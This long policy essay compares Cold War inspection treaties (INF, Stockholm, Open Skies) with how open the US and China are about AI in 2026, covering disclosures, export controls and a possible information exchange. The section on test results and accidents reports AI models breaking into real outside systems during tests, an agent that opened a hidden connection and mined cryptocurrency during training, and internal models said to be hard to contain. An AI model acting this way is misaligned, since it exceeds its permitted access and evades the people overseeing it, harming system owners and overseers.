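Until the mid-1980s, American and Soviet officials argued mostly about inspections that never took place. The Soviet Union then accepted visits to military exercises in 1986 and inspections of missile sites in 1987, and in 1992 Russia signed a treaty allowing observation flights over its whole territory. These agreements partly test the four views about who gains.

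### Washington and Moscow change places

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Europe, and the American Pershing II could hit Moscow with very little warning. Satellites could count fixed silos, but crews could move these missiles at night, so neither side could check a ban from space alone.

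In the first round of talks, which broke off in 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. Soviet officials refused because they thought inspectors would try to learn the "strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics" of their weapons. By October 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev met Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik, the Soviet Union was ready to accept intrusive inspection in principle, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

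In March 1987 the Americans again proposed inspections at any time and place, and to their surprise the Soviets accepted (National Security Archive, 2019). In April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough system than Washington was prepared to accept. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the American plan would take inspectors only to the gates of missile factories, while the Soviet plan would let them inside.

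American officials now had to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn in American factories about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Some called the original demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have entitled Soviet inspectors to visit Kellogg's cereal plant. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA recommended giving up on-site inspection altogether. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the more certain a state tries to be about its rival, the more it puts its own unrelated secrets at risk.

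The final treaty was much closer to the cautious American plan than to the Soviet offer. Inspectors could watch the gates of one missile plant on each side, and the Americans used an X-ray scanner at the Soviet plant to avoid opening every container. Less than a month before the signing, the two governments were still arguing about verification, partly because the United States wanted to keep Soviet inspectors out of some of its sites.

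On 8 December 1987, the day Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, the Soviet chief of staff, Sergei Akhromeev, discussed the next treaty with the American arms adviser Paul Nitze. When Akhromeev offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber, Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

Coe and Vaynman think some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs. If so, Moscow had adopted an old American tactic. But the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet arms official, show that the government was seriously considering factory inspections before Reykjavik.

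Whether or not the offers were sincere, the American response undermines the idea that an open state has nothing to lose from inspection. American officials had wanted access to Soviet factories for decades, but when they could have had it, they decided that Soviet visitors would learn too much in return. They may have overestimated this risk, since they were guessing what the visitors would notice.

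### The argument in the Politburo

The Soviet leadership had settled its internal argument about inspectors in August 1986, when the issue was inspecting troops rather than missiles. Thirty-five countries were negotiating in Stockholm on how to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely, and Western governments wanted the right to inspect military activities on Soviet territory.

Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had begun telling military leaders that the American demands for inspection were "harmless enough". At a Politburo meeting that month, Oleg Grinevski, who headed the Soviet side in the European security talks, argued that the Soviet Union would benefit because its inspectors would learn important things about American forces. Akhromeev objected that foreigners would see "all that shame" in the Soviet divisions, but the political members outvoted him.

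The government then sent Akhromeev to Stockholm to announce the decision he had opposed. His speech at the end of August was the real breakthrough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. In early September, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that the Soviets still wanted inspectors to use aircraft that the host country supplied and flew, and that NATO governments feared the host might supply defective planes to thwart an inspection. The conference reached agreement later that month. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, this was the first time the Soviet Union had accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory.

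Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the change to Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm, who together overcame opposition from the military and the KGB. Hotta does not think the nuclear accident at Chernobyl that April was decisive.

The dispute matters because the people who would lose most from inspection did not make the decision. Suppose a general reports that a division has 100 working tanks, and an American inspector finds that only 60 of them run. The general may lose his job, while both the Americans and Gorbachev have learned something useful about the Soviet army. Coe and Vaynman note that inspections could give Gorbachev more control over the military and its industries, which were often good at hiding their problems from Moscow too.

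Shevardnadze later admitted that secrecy had mostly hidden "weaknesses and inadequacies", which supports this explanation. But he had argued for inspections and won, so he had good reason in his 1991 memoir to make his opponents look self-serving. Two Soviet participants, Aleksandr Savelev and Nikolai Detinov, provide better support. They wrote that several government agencies studied the question in the mid-1980s and concluded that earlier fears of inspection had been exaggerated.

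Akhromeev may also have had a sound military point, because NATO planners would certainly have liked to know which Soviet divisions were in poor shape. But revealing this in 1986 was much less dangerous for the Soviet Union than revealing its four intercontinental missiles would have been in 1961. By 1986 it had thousands of long-range warheads, and no Western government was likely to invade on learning that some Soviet tanks did not start.

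### Thirteen years of missile inspections

The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and provided for several kinds of inspection, which the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists:

- In baseline inspections, during the first months, inspectors visited every declared facility to check the figures the other side had supplied.
- In elimination inspections, they watched the other side destroy its missiles and launchers.
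- In close-out inspections, they confirmed that a site had stopped all work on the banned missiles.
- Short-notice inspections let them check sites with little warning. Each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five.
- For continuous monitoring, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at a missile plant around the clock. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets to Magna in Utah.

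The baseline inspections gave the Americans the initial count that McCloy had asked Khrushchev for in 1961. The treaty also met Khrushchev's main condition, that inspections come with disarmament. Disarmament made the inspections less dangerous for the host, because the location of an SS-20 is useful to an American bomber crew only while the missile exists, and the Soviet Union had to destroy all of its SS-20s within three years.

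Neither side's inspectors did the same amount of work:

| | Soviet Union and successor states | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared facilities | 133 | 31 |
| Missiles destroyed | 1,846 | 846 |
| Inspections received | 851 | 540 |
| Inspections per declared facility | about 6 | about 17 |

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine divided the inspections of American sites among themselves, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012).

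The United States carried out 311 more inspections than it received, largely because the Soviets had more than four times as many sites to check and more than twice as many missiles to destroy. In the first three years, 129 American teams went to watch eliminations, while American escorts accompanied Soviet teams to 64, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The extra American visits would have been necessary even if the Soviet Union had been an open state.

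Each side could make 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years. Both used all 60 they were allowed in the first three years, the Federation of American Scientists reports. The full quota allowed about six visits for every declared American facility but fewer than two for every Soviet one, so equal quotas let the Soviets look at American sites more closely.

The number of visits is a poor measure of new information, however. On 1 July 1988 American inspectors entered an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, a kind of site no American officer could have visited a few years earlier. The same day, 50 Soviet inspectors landed in California on their way to sites that included a former cruise missile factory in San Diego. They could probably have read a good deal about that factory beforehand. The first American visit to Rechitsa may well have revealed more than ten Soviet visits to San Diego would have. The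 United States probably learned more from the treaty overall, but the inspection counts can't prove it.

Gorbachev also accepted an unequal bargain over the missiles. When Soviet officers complained that their side was destroying many more than the Americans, he told the Politburo that this was worth doing to "clear Europe from nuclear weapons". The treaty removed the American missiles, which had been a special threat because of their short flight time. He judged the deal by whether the Soviet Union would be safer, which is how a leader should judge it on the view that both sides can gain.

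Both governments praised the inspections when they ended in 2001. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) quotes the Russian Foreign Ministry calling them an "unprecedented valuable experience". The ministry also said it was using the same methods in other agreements. Officials tend to praise their treaties on such occasions, but Moscow would probably have been less enthusiastic about reusing the methods if it had lost important secrets.

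The fear that the secretive side would cheat is harder to assess. American officials understood that the Soviets could hide some violations from inspectors, who could visit only particular sites. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections had ended 18 years earlier, though the ban remained in force, so the dispute doesn't show how well they prevented cheating.

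### Who gained from Open Skies

In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea of observation flights, and this time Moscow agreed to negotiate. According to Clear and Block's *The Treaty on Open Skies* (1999), the Soviets argued in 1990 for weaker sensors and for sharing the data among all members, because they thought the West would otherwise use its better technology to spy on them.

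The Americans opposed sharing the data because a country could study its rival's photographs of it, see which of its weapons were visible, and hide them better next time.

The Soviets got most of what they wanted on both points. The treaty limited optical cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, good enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to identify the model of tank. It also let any member buy the data from any flight. In return, in November 1991, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to opening all its territory. Twenty-five countries, including Russia, signed the treaty in March 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

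The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) is the best public account of what the United States expected to gain and lose from the treaty. The committee found that the flights would not bring the United States significant new information, because American satellites already took better pictures. The flights would still have a few minor benefits, such as giving diplomats photographs they could show in public without revealing what the satellites could do, and helping arms inspectors find their way around a site.

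The committee expected the losses to be small too. Russia also had satellites, so only some of the permitted sensors were likely to give it new information. An observing country had to announce its arrival 72 hours ahead and then wait at least 24 hours after submitting its flight plan, which gave a base time to move a secret aircraft indoors. The committee was less sure about private companies outside the defense industry, whose trade secrets might be visible from the air. At the time of the hearing, no government department had a formal duty to warn these companies.

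Russia and Belarus, which counted as one member for this purpose, had to accept up to 42 flights a year, the same number as the United States. But for the first period of the treaty, members claimed 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, eight of them for the United States, and only four over the United States, all for Russia and Belarus. No NATO country asked to fly over another. Identical obligations would therefore have produced seven times as many flights over the more secretive side, mainly because its neighbors were worried about it.

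The Russians could also insist that visitors use a Russian plane with Russian cameras, a right known as the taxi option. The committee feared this would make American flights even less useful, because the plane Russia planned to use at first had to fly low to get pictures of the permitted quality and so could not cover much ground. The committee advised the United States not to use its full quota after the first year or two unless the flights proved valuable.

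If neither large power stood to learn much, why did either want the treaty? The chief American negotiator told the committee that most of the new information would go to the countries without satellites. Hungary, for example, had relied on the Soviet Union for such intelligence and no longer could or wanted to. In the map case, A's satellites have already found most of B's sites, so A gains little from flying over them. A small neighbor that has found only five of B's sites could gain a great deal from the same flight, despite being weaker than both A and B.

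This counts against the simplest version of the view that transparency favors the strong. But the Soviets had pressed for limits on the cameras to stop the West from using its technical lead, and a treaty without those limits might have turned out differently.

### How the flights ended

The Open Skies Treaty came into force in January 2002, and by 2019 its members had made more than 1,500 flights, according to The Fulcrum. In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using photographs from the flights to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision weapons.

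This accusation closely resembled the Soviet charge of the 1950s, except that it now came from the more open country. The accusation against Russia is plausible. The Federation of American Scientists' 1996 introduction to the treaty had warned that a skilled analyst could learn from a plant's layout, power sources and cooling ponds.

In 1996, Open Skies flights could reveal details that commercial satellites could not. By 2020, commercial satellites took sharper pictures than the treaty allowed, and Russia had satellites of its own, so Russian planners did not need the flights to find an American power station. Those who complained may therefore have been right about Russia's purpose but exaggerated the damage.

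Washington's second complaint was that Russia had broken the rules when it restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and near its border with Georgia. Russia denied any violation, but American officials said the treaty had become one-sided, because Russia could photograph American bases in Europe while limiting what others saw in Russia. This fits the fear that a secretive state will accept openness from others and evade its own obligations. Still, a blocked flight is much easier to notice than a hidden missile, because the other members knew at once what they had not been allowed to see. Critics of the withdrawal thought diplomacy could have dealt with the restrictions.

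European governments urged the United States to stay in the Open Skies Treaty, since many of them had no comparable satellites and the flights let them watch Russian forces without depending on American intelligence. The United States left anyway in November 2020. Russia announced its departure in January 2021 and left that December, arguing that the remaining members could not guarantee they would keep their photographs of Russia from the Americans. Russia's complaint about reciprocity was reasonable, because it could no longer fly over the United States. However, American satellites were photographing Russia anyway.

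The participation of the countries that gained most therefore mattered less than that of the United States and Russia, which each had little to lose by leaving because they could still watch each other from space. The main parties to a treaty are likely to lose interest if it is designed mainly to benefit third parties.

### Why the cases leave the question open

Moscow was still refusing inspectors in 1983 but had changed its mind by 1986. The leadership had changed, and the new leaders cared less about protecting the generals. The gap in openness between the two countries was nearly as wide in 1986 as in 1983, so it alone cannot explain the shift. Military strength cannot explain it either, since the Soviet arsenal was already enormous in 1983. The 1986 dispute does not necessarily mean that Soviet secrecy had always been about embarrassment.

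But the new leaders also had many other aims, including better relations with the West, which Gorbachev wanted. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to make a major new offer because Reagan was politically weak and had only two years left in office. A leader who badly wants an agreement may give up important secrets to get it. We can't tell how much each motive contributed from one country and one change of leadership.

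Both governments allowed only the inspections they judged safe enough, so the inspections that took place are a poor guide to how dangerous others might have been. The INF inspectors looked mostly at missiles that were about to be scrapped, and the Open Skies crews used cameras that everyone had agreed to limit. Neither treaty did obvious harm, but that is little evidence of what would have happened if Soviet inspectors had toured American atomic laboratories in 1951, or if the Americans had located Khrushchev's four missiles ten years later.

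Some of the missing evidence probably exists. The Senate committee wrote a longer, classified version of its report, and the intelligence agencies gave the committee a separate assessment of what the United States would gain and lose from the flights. Both were forecasts, so later reviews of what the flights actually revealed would be more useful. For the missile treaty, the best evidence would be the intelligence reports that each side wrote after its inspectors came home, especially if historians could trace something an inspector saw to a later weapon design or target list.

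Soviet military papers from before 1985 would help to show whether the generals feared for their bases or their reputations, because they did not yet have to persuade a leader who wanted inspections. The United States could test part of Pompeo's claim without Russian documents. Russian crews had to submit their flight plans in advance, so American officials know which routes they chose and could publish how often the flights passed over power stations compared with military bases.

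## Which country is more open about AI

In 1955 the Soviet Union was clearly more secretive than the United States. With AI, whether the United States or China is more open depends on the subject. American companies publish more about their models' risks and their own spending, and reporters find out more about what they don't publish. Chinese companies publish more about how they built their best models, and several release those models for free.

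All of this concerns companies, and a government can be secretive about AI even when information about its country's companies is public. The Chinese government can remain secretive when a Chinese company publishes its model weights (the trained parameters), as can the Pentagon when information leaks from OpenAI.

| Kind of information | United States | China | More open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Many papers, but few details of the best models | Often detailed reports on leading models | China, for leading models |
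| Model weights | Leading companies keep their best models closed | Several leading companies let anyone download theirs | China |
| Training methods | Mostly secret | Partly published, but training data secret | China |
| Measured capabilities | Long test reports from companies; secret government tests | Fewer published safety tests, but outsiders can test open models themselves | About even |
| Compute | Spending visible in company filings; compute per model usually secret | Some filings and tenders; chip holdings hard to trace | United States |
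| Safety incidents | Several companies have disclosed serious ones | Few disclosures | United States |
| Unreleased models | Leaks and some company statements | Very little | United States |
| Military work | Budgets and many contracts public; classified work hidden | Many purchase notices public; strategy and results hidden | United States, by a little |

The last column is a judgment about late 2026, and some of the rows are close.

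### Papers, weights and methods

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published most of those details for its V3 model. The model had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using about 2.8 million hours of chip time.

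Anyone can estimate the training compute from these figures. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, so DeepSeek needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. Outsiders have to guess these inputs for GPT-4. But DeepSeek kept its training data secret and left earlier research and experiments out of its count of chip time. A rival would especially like to know about that earlier work.

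Chinese companies have kept releasing weights since then. Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, but did not. Webster thinks the companies have good commercial reasons for openness. A free model attracts attention, investors and talent, and a company short of chips would struggle to serve all its users itself.

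Chinese openness is also partly a result of American openness. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. American companies still release some open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, but not their best ones. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) point out in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that both countries' AI action plans now call for open models, which is a change of direction for the United States.

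As a result, Americans can examine the best Chinese models much more closely than Chinese researchers can examine the best American ones. An American official can download Kimi K3, remove its safeguards and test it for months without Beijing knowing. A Chinese researcher usually has to reach a leading American model through a foreign proxy, because the companies do not officially serve China, and even then sees only the model's answers. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities tolerated such access until recently but have now told users to uninstall Anthropic's models.

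### What the transparency index found

The most careful comparison of what companies disclose is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), compiled by researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. They give each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing a model's size, where its training data came from and how people use the model. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for the latest edition, dated December 2025. Aigazine, a news site, lists most of the individual scores.

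| Home country | Scores out of 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| United States | IBM 95, Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Meta 31, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 43 |
| China | DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 | 29 |
| Elsewhere | AI21 Labs (Israel) 66, Mistral (France) 18 | 42 |

The American lead of 14 points comes almost entirely from IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and do not make the most capable models. Without them, the American average is 31, two points above the Chinese average. The comparison covers only two Chinese companies, too few to represent the country, and omits ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai.

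American companies outscored foreign ones mainly on disclosures about what happens after release, such as usage data and ways to hold the company to account. Six companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero on basic facts about the model, such as its size and design. Neither Chinese company was among the six. As a group, the five developers of open-weight models outscored the eight others in every area.

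The index counts all its indicators equally, which limits its usefulness for questions about rivals. A company scores as much for publishing its energy use as for publishing its model's design, although a competitor would care far more about the design.

The method may also have lowered some companies' scores. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. The researchers had to write the reports for DeepSeek, Alibaba, Anthropic, xAI and two others from public material, with help from an AI agent, and they could have missed something. The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, all of which their makers have since replaced.

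Stanford University (2025) described the whole AI industry as opaque about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how this affects society. Companies are also becoming less cooperative. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. OpenAI's transparency score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, partly because the researchers had made several indicators stricter.

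### Test results and accidents

American companies are more forthcoming about their models' risks. When Anthropic or OpenAI releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document describing the tests it ran, including whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But each company chooses its own tests, and results are hard to compare across companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on the standard tests of fairness, privacy and similar qualities.

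Since January 2026, California has required some of this disclosure by law. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed those risks. They may black out trade secrets and security details. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so Chinese officials could not get them that way. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

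Before Chinese companies offer a chatbot to the public, they must register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and submit a safety assessment, mostly about political and other forbidden content. The Chinese government may therefore know more about Chinese models than the US government knows about some American ones. The regulator publishes the names of registered services and their providers but not the assessments, so the public learns little more than that a model has passed.

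Outsiders can make up for much of this by testing the open models themselves. Webster cites a joint analysis in which American and British government testers rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind. In The Wire China, Loke and Casper mention that a think tank linked to the Chinese government has tested 15 leading Chinese open models for coding, looking for misuse and other risks. A missing system card is therefore much less of an obstacle for an open model than for a closed one.

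Accidents are different, because outsiders can't download a company's logs. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic published its findings in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

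Chinese developers have disclosed accidents too, although less often. In *Let It Flow*, a technical report from the end of 2025, a team linked to Alibaba described an agent that, without being asked, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency.

The number of disclosures does not show whose models misbehave more. A Chinese laboratory that has reported nothing may have had no accident, may have failed to notice one, or may have decided to keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a July assessment of safety practices, gives some reason to doubt the first explanation in DeepSeek's case, because its reviewers gave the company a failing grade. They also failed xAI and Mistral, and the index describes poor safety as a global problem rather than a regional one.

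### Money, chips and hidden models

American securities law requires Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to report their capital spending every three months. An analyst in Beijing can read these filings and see roughly how fast each company is building data centers, but the filings do not show how much computing power went into any one model. If a company reports spending $40 billion in a quarter, an outsider cannot tell whether it will use the new chips to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions.

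Some Chinese companies make similar disclosures. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so it files with the American regulator, and Z.ai and MiniMax published prospectuses before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Chinese state-owned telephone companies publish tenders for AI servers. ByteDance and DeepSeek are private and reveal less. DeepSeek may have to disclose more soon, since it reportedly raised $15 billion in October ahead of a listing (Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Chips that companies have smuggled in or rented abroad are the hardest to trace, because their owners have strong legal and commercial reasons to keep quiet.

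In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports how well its successive base models predicted text they had not seen before, in this case OpenAI's own code. A base model has been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Companies usually keep such data private. METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, used the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the models' error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

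A curve of this kind shows how fast a laboratory is improving, but not how. DeepSeek disclosed almost the reverse in 2024, telling readers a lot about one model's design and very little about what the company would do next. Outsiders also cannot easily check OpenAI's figures, because they have neither the models nor the code.

Two days later, the public learned about the models behind such curves from people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who talked to a reporter. Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. An American laboratory can keep a model from the public for a while, but hiding that the model exists is much harder.

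California requires a little more. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The state keeps these summaries confidential as well.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable account of the unreleased models at DeepSeek, Alibaba or ByteDance. The gap between their internal and public models may be smaller, since companies that depend on free releases for attention have reason to release quickly, but this is a guess. Leaks do happen in China. In July 2026 three people told Reuters about confidential meetings between Chinese officials and AI companies (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). They said the officials' plans covered unreleased models, but gave no details of the models themselves.

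### How both governments began to control release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of the most capable American models. According to Just Security, the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify, and the government then gets 30 days of access to each one. The law firm Paul, Weiss warned that the government might never publish the benchmarks.

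Ten days later the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary review and ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the order unprecedented. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights, and the department had long held that using software over the internet was not an export. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut off every customer, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

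On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to approved American organizations. The same day OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the administration's request, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the department soon withdrew the June order for both Anthropic models. In early July, however, Anthropic still offered Mythos only to selected organizations.

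The permanent system is harder to describe because the government has not published it. Officials finished a framework for testing frontier models in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered or who had access to it. The White House has no plans to publish the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but Axios learned that it does not restrict open models once they are released.

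In September six American companies also promised to accept independent audits, as Duball described in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The auditors would see the results, but the public might not.

China moved in the same direction over the same months, but less far than some accounts suggest. Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best models, both open and closed. The people who described the meetings did not know when or whether any limits would take effect, and thought they might apply only to future models. A week later, in mid-July, MacCarthy made the stronger claim that China was moving toward "requiring its most capable AI models to be closed". According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, one option was to stop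 foreigners from downloading the weights while still letting them use the models as a service. That would have left foreigners with about the same view of Chinese models that Chinese users have of American ones.

On 17 July Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China must encourage "open source and openness". In the same speech he called for security and control. Webster concluded in August that the government wanted both and had not decided how to balance them.

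On 16 October, Chinese officials issued a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 23 AI technologies, including some large models, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The draft would exempt access through websites and apps and anything already public, and would simplify licenses for open-source exports. The outright ban would cover models trained on sensitive national data and agents built for critical infrastructure, defense and core government work, according to the state-run Global Times report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

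The draft catalogue also sets thresholds for large models, which Stan lists as training compute above 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability among the top ten in the world. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek's V3 would have needed about 30 times as much compute to cross the first threshold. The third could matter more, because it covers the models that foreigners most want to examine, however little compute a company used to train them.

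The October plan does not require companies to close their best models. Exporters had to begin registering some transfers at once, and within a week an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release open models abroad. The comment period ended on 15 November, and officials do not seem to have issued final rules by early December. Chinese officials are setting up a system for controlling model releases. They have so far let companies proceed, but they could use the system to block a future model without new legislation.

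In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese government was more open than the American one about its rules for releasing AI models. It published a draft and invited comments for a month, while the American government kept its benchmarks classified and its framework private. But American companies and their customers have other ways to find out what their government is doing. One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the June order, and such a case can force officials to defend their reasons in open court. A Chinese company would be unlikely to sue its own commerce ministry.

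### Military work and ties to the state

Each government hides most of its military AI, but neither can buy everything in secret. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though outsiders learned very little about what the models would do. A later dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was public enough for Axios to report that the company was on a Pentagon blacklist.

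The Chinese armed forces publish many notices of what they want to buy and who has won the contract. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University studied nearly 350 contracts for AI equipment from 2020. They found that the military was buying AI for reconnaissance, autonomous vehicles, logistics and other uses, and that most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than the big state-owned arms makers. A purchase notice can show that a unit wanted software to recognize ships in photographs, but not whether the software worked. The most secret projects presumably have no public notice.

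A company that sells to the Chinese military is not necessarily under its control, just as OpenAI and Google sell to the Pentagon without being controlled by it. On 8 June 2026 the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it considers to be helping the Chinese military, according to CISTEC, a Japanese center for trade security. The Chinese government called the list discriminatory. Alibaba sued the department the same month, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion center. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny having military ties, according to the Future of Life Institute.

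Being on the list is weak evidence by itself. In 2021 an American judge blocked the department from listing the phone maker Xiaomi, and the department then dropped the listing. Officials had relied mainly on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. The department may have better evidence against Alibaba, and the lawsuit may reveal some of it.

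The Chinese state has great power over these companies. Its 2017 intelligence law obliges organizations to assist intelligence work, and Webster has no doubt that officials could stop a company from releasing a model "through legal or other means". But having this power isn't evidence that officials have given a particular order. The Commerce Department's June letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, yet few people would conclude that Anthropic's research belongs to the American state.

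Foreigners have also been losing access to some Chinese sources. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut many foreign subscribers off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. In May of that year, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had tightened access to Chinese data partly because American think tanks, including the Georgetown center behind *Harnessed Lightning*, had learned so much from it. In 2026 the government extended travel curbs to leading AI researchers at private companies, according to The Straits Times, so foreign colleagues will have fewer chances to hear about their work at conferences.

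The restrictions on data were far from complete. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), researchers at the same Georgetown center still collected more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. But a rival cannot count on a source that stays public only until the rival makes good use of it.

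## What an AI exchange would add to what each side knows

A state's gain from an exchange depends on how much it learns and what it can do with the new facts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China already knows 70 percent of the relevant facts about American AI, the United States knows 30 percent of those about Chinese AI, and an exchange brings both to 80 percent. The United States learns 50 percentage points more and China learns 10. If every point were equally useful, the United States would gain five times as much as China.

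The points probably aren't equally useful, because what the open side has kept hidden may matter most, as in the map case. If each remaining American point is worth more than five Chinese ones, China gains more from the exchange even though it learns fewer points.

The break-even figure also falls as the exchange becomes more thorough. If the exchange brought both sides only to 75 percent, the United States would learn 45 points and China five, so each point China learned would have to be worth more than nine times each point the United States learned for China to gain more. If it brought both to 100 percent, the United States would learn 70 points and China 30, and a ratio of a little over 2.3 would be enough. Similarly, the CIA thought in 1951 that the early phases of a census would favor the United States and the later ones might not.

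For training methods the starting shares may be reversed, because Chinese companies have published more about how they built their best models. If the United States knows 70 percent of Chinese methods and China knows 30 percent of American ones, the same exchange would add 10 percentage points to what the United States knows and 50 to what China knows. The United States would gain more only if a Chinese method were worth more than five American ones, which is unlikely while American laboratories lead.

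A single estimate for all of AI would therefore be misleading. The table gives a rough guess for each of six measures, ordered from least to most intrusive, on the assumption that both governments report honestly.

| Measure | What it can prove | What else it reveals | Who probably gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Very little alone, but the recipient can check its own systems | What an unreleased model can do | United States, slightly |
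| Shared test results | How one model did on certain tests | The model's weak points | China, slightly |
| Declared training runs | Little until someone checks them | How fast a developer is moving | Depends on the threshold |
| Chip inventories | How many chips are at declared sites | Smuggling routes and possible targets | United States |
| Records of chip use | That declared chips did no forbidden run | Schedules and bottlenecks | Hard to say |
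| Access to laboratories or models | The most, including some facts about research | Training methods | China |

### Incident notices

The notices Bessent proposed in September would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

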